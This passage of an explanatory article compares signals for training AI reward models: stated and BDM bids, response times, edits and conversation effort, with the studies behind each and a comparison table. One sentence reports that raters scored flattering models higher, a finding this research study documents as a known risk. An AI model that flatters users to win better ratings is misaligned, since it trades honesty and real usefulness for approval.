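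The labelers never paid anything, and people often state more than they would pay. A labeler who doubled every amount wouldn't affect the training, because the researchers divided each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation. But if she exaggerated only the improvements that sounded important, the model would learn the wrong priorities. Dividing by the standard deviation also assumes that every labeler's preferences vary equally in strength, which can't be checked from their answers.

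Two studies from 2026 used the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, in which people do best by bidding what the item is worth to them, but neither made people pay. In *Artificial Aesthetics*, Karim (2026) told 117 people that they could spend up to $15 on access to their preferred model. Their average bid was $6.70. Each additional point in their rating of the beauty of a model's writing went with a bid about 52 cents higher, which was not statistically significant. Karim notes that people may have bid less carefully because the payments were not real.

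In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people talk to four models, rate them and make hypothetical bids for a weekly subscription. People's highest rating and highest bid went to the same model 72% of the time. This suggests that ratings and bids measure much the same thing, but not that either would match what people really pay. People also gave higher ratings to models that flattered them, so measuring the strength of their preferences more accurately won't necessarily produce a model that serves them better.

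### How long the choice took

A rater's response time is another clue to how strongly she prefers an answer. It is a by-product of choosing rather than something she gives up to get what she wants, and a longer time suggests a weaker preference, whereas more effort suggests a stronger one. Someone who walks for an hour to a café probably wants to go there, but she probably likes two cafés about equally if she takes an hour to choose between them.

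Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a *drift-diffusion model* to describe this. The rater gradually gathers noisy evidence about the two answers and decides when it favors one strongly enough. The bigger the gap in value, the faster the evidence builds up. With suitable units, the model implies:

gap in value = (share picking A − share picking B) / average decision time

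The table shows what the model predicts for three gaps.

| Gap in value | Chance of picking the better answer | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 6 | 99.999% | 0.17 |

An observer who saw only the rater's choices would need a huge number of them to tell a gap of 3 from a gap of 6. Decision times make this much easier, because doubling the gap halves the time. But the observer has to know how cautious the rater is, since a cautious rater takes longer over every choice.

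Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, showed that response times can also prevent mistakes about which option someone prefers. Suppose a woman's tastes vary from day to day. On 60% of days, tea is worth 1 unit more to her than coffee, and on the other 40%, coffee is worth 3 units more. She picks tea more often, even though coffee is worth 0.6 units more to her on average. She picks coffee faster than tea, because the difference in value is larger on the days she prefers coffee.

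They proved that an observer can avoid this mistake by checking her choices against every possible time limit. If she has chosen tea at least as often as coffee within every limit, tea must be worth at least as much to her on average. This holds however her tastes vary, as long as larger gaps in value produce faster choices. In the example, her fastest choices are all for coffee, so her choices fail the test and the observer should not conclude that she prefers tea.

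If the variation is symmetric, response times can reveal preferences between options that someone has never compared. Suppose she usually picks juice over both tea and coffee, but takes longer to choose when the alternative is tea. Then tea is probably closer to juice in value, so she probably prefers it to coffee. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) makes a related theoretical argument that picks alone aren't always enough to adapt a reward model to a new kind of user, but picks and response times together are.

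People can infer what someone prefers from how quickly she decides. In *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*, Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024) recorded 16 people choosing between ways to split points with someone else. Another 46 people watched some of these decisions and estimated each person's ideal split. If someone hesitates between keeping 60% and 80% of the points, for example, her ideal is probably about 70%.

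Observers learned something about preferences from decision speed, but they learned much more from the choices themselves. When they saw only how long each decision took, their final estimates had a correlation of 0.41 with the true preferences, compared with 0.84 when they saw only the choices. Showing them the times as well as the choices didn't improve the correlation.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, developed a way to train reward models on response times:

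1. It groups the comparisons by rater, because some people are slower than others.
2. It ranks each rater's comparisons from fastest to slowest.
3. It trains the reward model to give faster comparisons larger gaps between the preferred answer and the other one.

The method uses only the order of the response times, so one very slow response, perhaps because of a coffee break, does little harm. In simulations, it matched ordinary training with 61% to 83% of the data.

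However, response times didn't help with MultiPref, a real dataset of judgments from 227 crowdworkers. The workers also had to rate each answer in several categories and explain their choices, so the recorded times included much more than the decision. Using the workers' ratings of how strongly they preferred an answer raised the benchmark score by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Using the level of agreement between four workers raised it by 3.0 points, but agreement isn't the same as strength of preference, because four people can all slightly prefer the same answer.

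A deeper problem with using response times to decide which improvements matter most is that they also depend on how hard each improvement is to judge. A rater can spot a spelling mistake in a second but may need several minutes to check a dose of medicine. If faster responses are taken to mean stronger preferences, we would infer that she cares more about the spelling.

### Effort spent fixing an answer

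Editing a model's draft takes effort. If someone makes an improvement, it is worth at least that effort to her, and if she notices a possible improvement but leaves the draft alone, it is worth at most the effort it would have taken.

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) uses people's edits to a language model's drafts in three ways. It treats the amount of editing as a cost the model should learn to reduce, and the edited version both as an example to imitate and as preferred to the draft. Combining all three worked better than using any one alone, but only in tests with simulated users.

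How much text an edit changes is a crude measure of effort and a worse measure of importance. Changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" takes one keystroke, but it could matter more than rewriting a page.

Large edits don't always mean that the draft was bad, either. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined data from 30,000 medical visits for which an AI tool had drafted notes. They estimate that in over 45% of the edited notes, the clinician had added information the model could not have known. In tests with partly artificial data, models trained on all the edits produced more unsupported statements. Filtering out additions the model could not have known, along with edits that reflected personal style, largely prevented this and kept much of the benefit of training.

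The effort people put into a conversation is an even weaker guide to their preferences. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, the model people wrote to first or most was the one they said they liked best only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with about 25% expected by chance with four models. People may write more to a model because they like it, or because it keeps misunderstanding them.

### Comparing the sources

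| Source | What it reveals | Cost to collect | How it can mislead | Use in training so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks | Which answer is better | Low | Trivial and vital improvements count equally | Standard for large models |
| Ratings | Rough strength | Slightly more than picks | No fixed unit; people use the scale differently | Used for large models, with shrinking gains as data grew |
| Stated payments | Strength in money | About 6–10% more time than picks | People may exaggerate; a dollar isn't worth the same to everyone | 25,000 judgments and a small model |
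| Real payments | A price the person will really pay | High: needs money and something worth buying | Wealth affects what people will pay | The two 2026 bidding studies took no payments |
| Response time | How easy the choice was | Almost nothing | Reading, distraction and checking facts all take time | Helped in simulations but not on MultiPref |
| Observed effort | A minimum value for the improvement | Little, if people already edit answers | Effort is hard to measure and may have another purpose | Edits used for large models, but only to rank answers |

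The last entry in the table is Llama 3, for which Meta had people improve some of the preferred answers. As *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* explains, the reward model learned that the edited answer was better than the original, but not how much work the editing took.

Developers couldn't get real payments just by charging their current labelers. Someone paid to judge an explanation of data structures may have no use for it, so she would rather keep her money than buy the better version. When she says how much she would pay, she is probably guessing what the answer would be worth to someone who needed it.

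A developer could instead let people bid for a better answer to their own question, and charge them using the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method. Users would then have a reason not to exaggerate, at least if they cared only about that answer and not about influencing the model's training. But if the developer added up the bids, the model would learn to give more weight to the preferences of people with more money.
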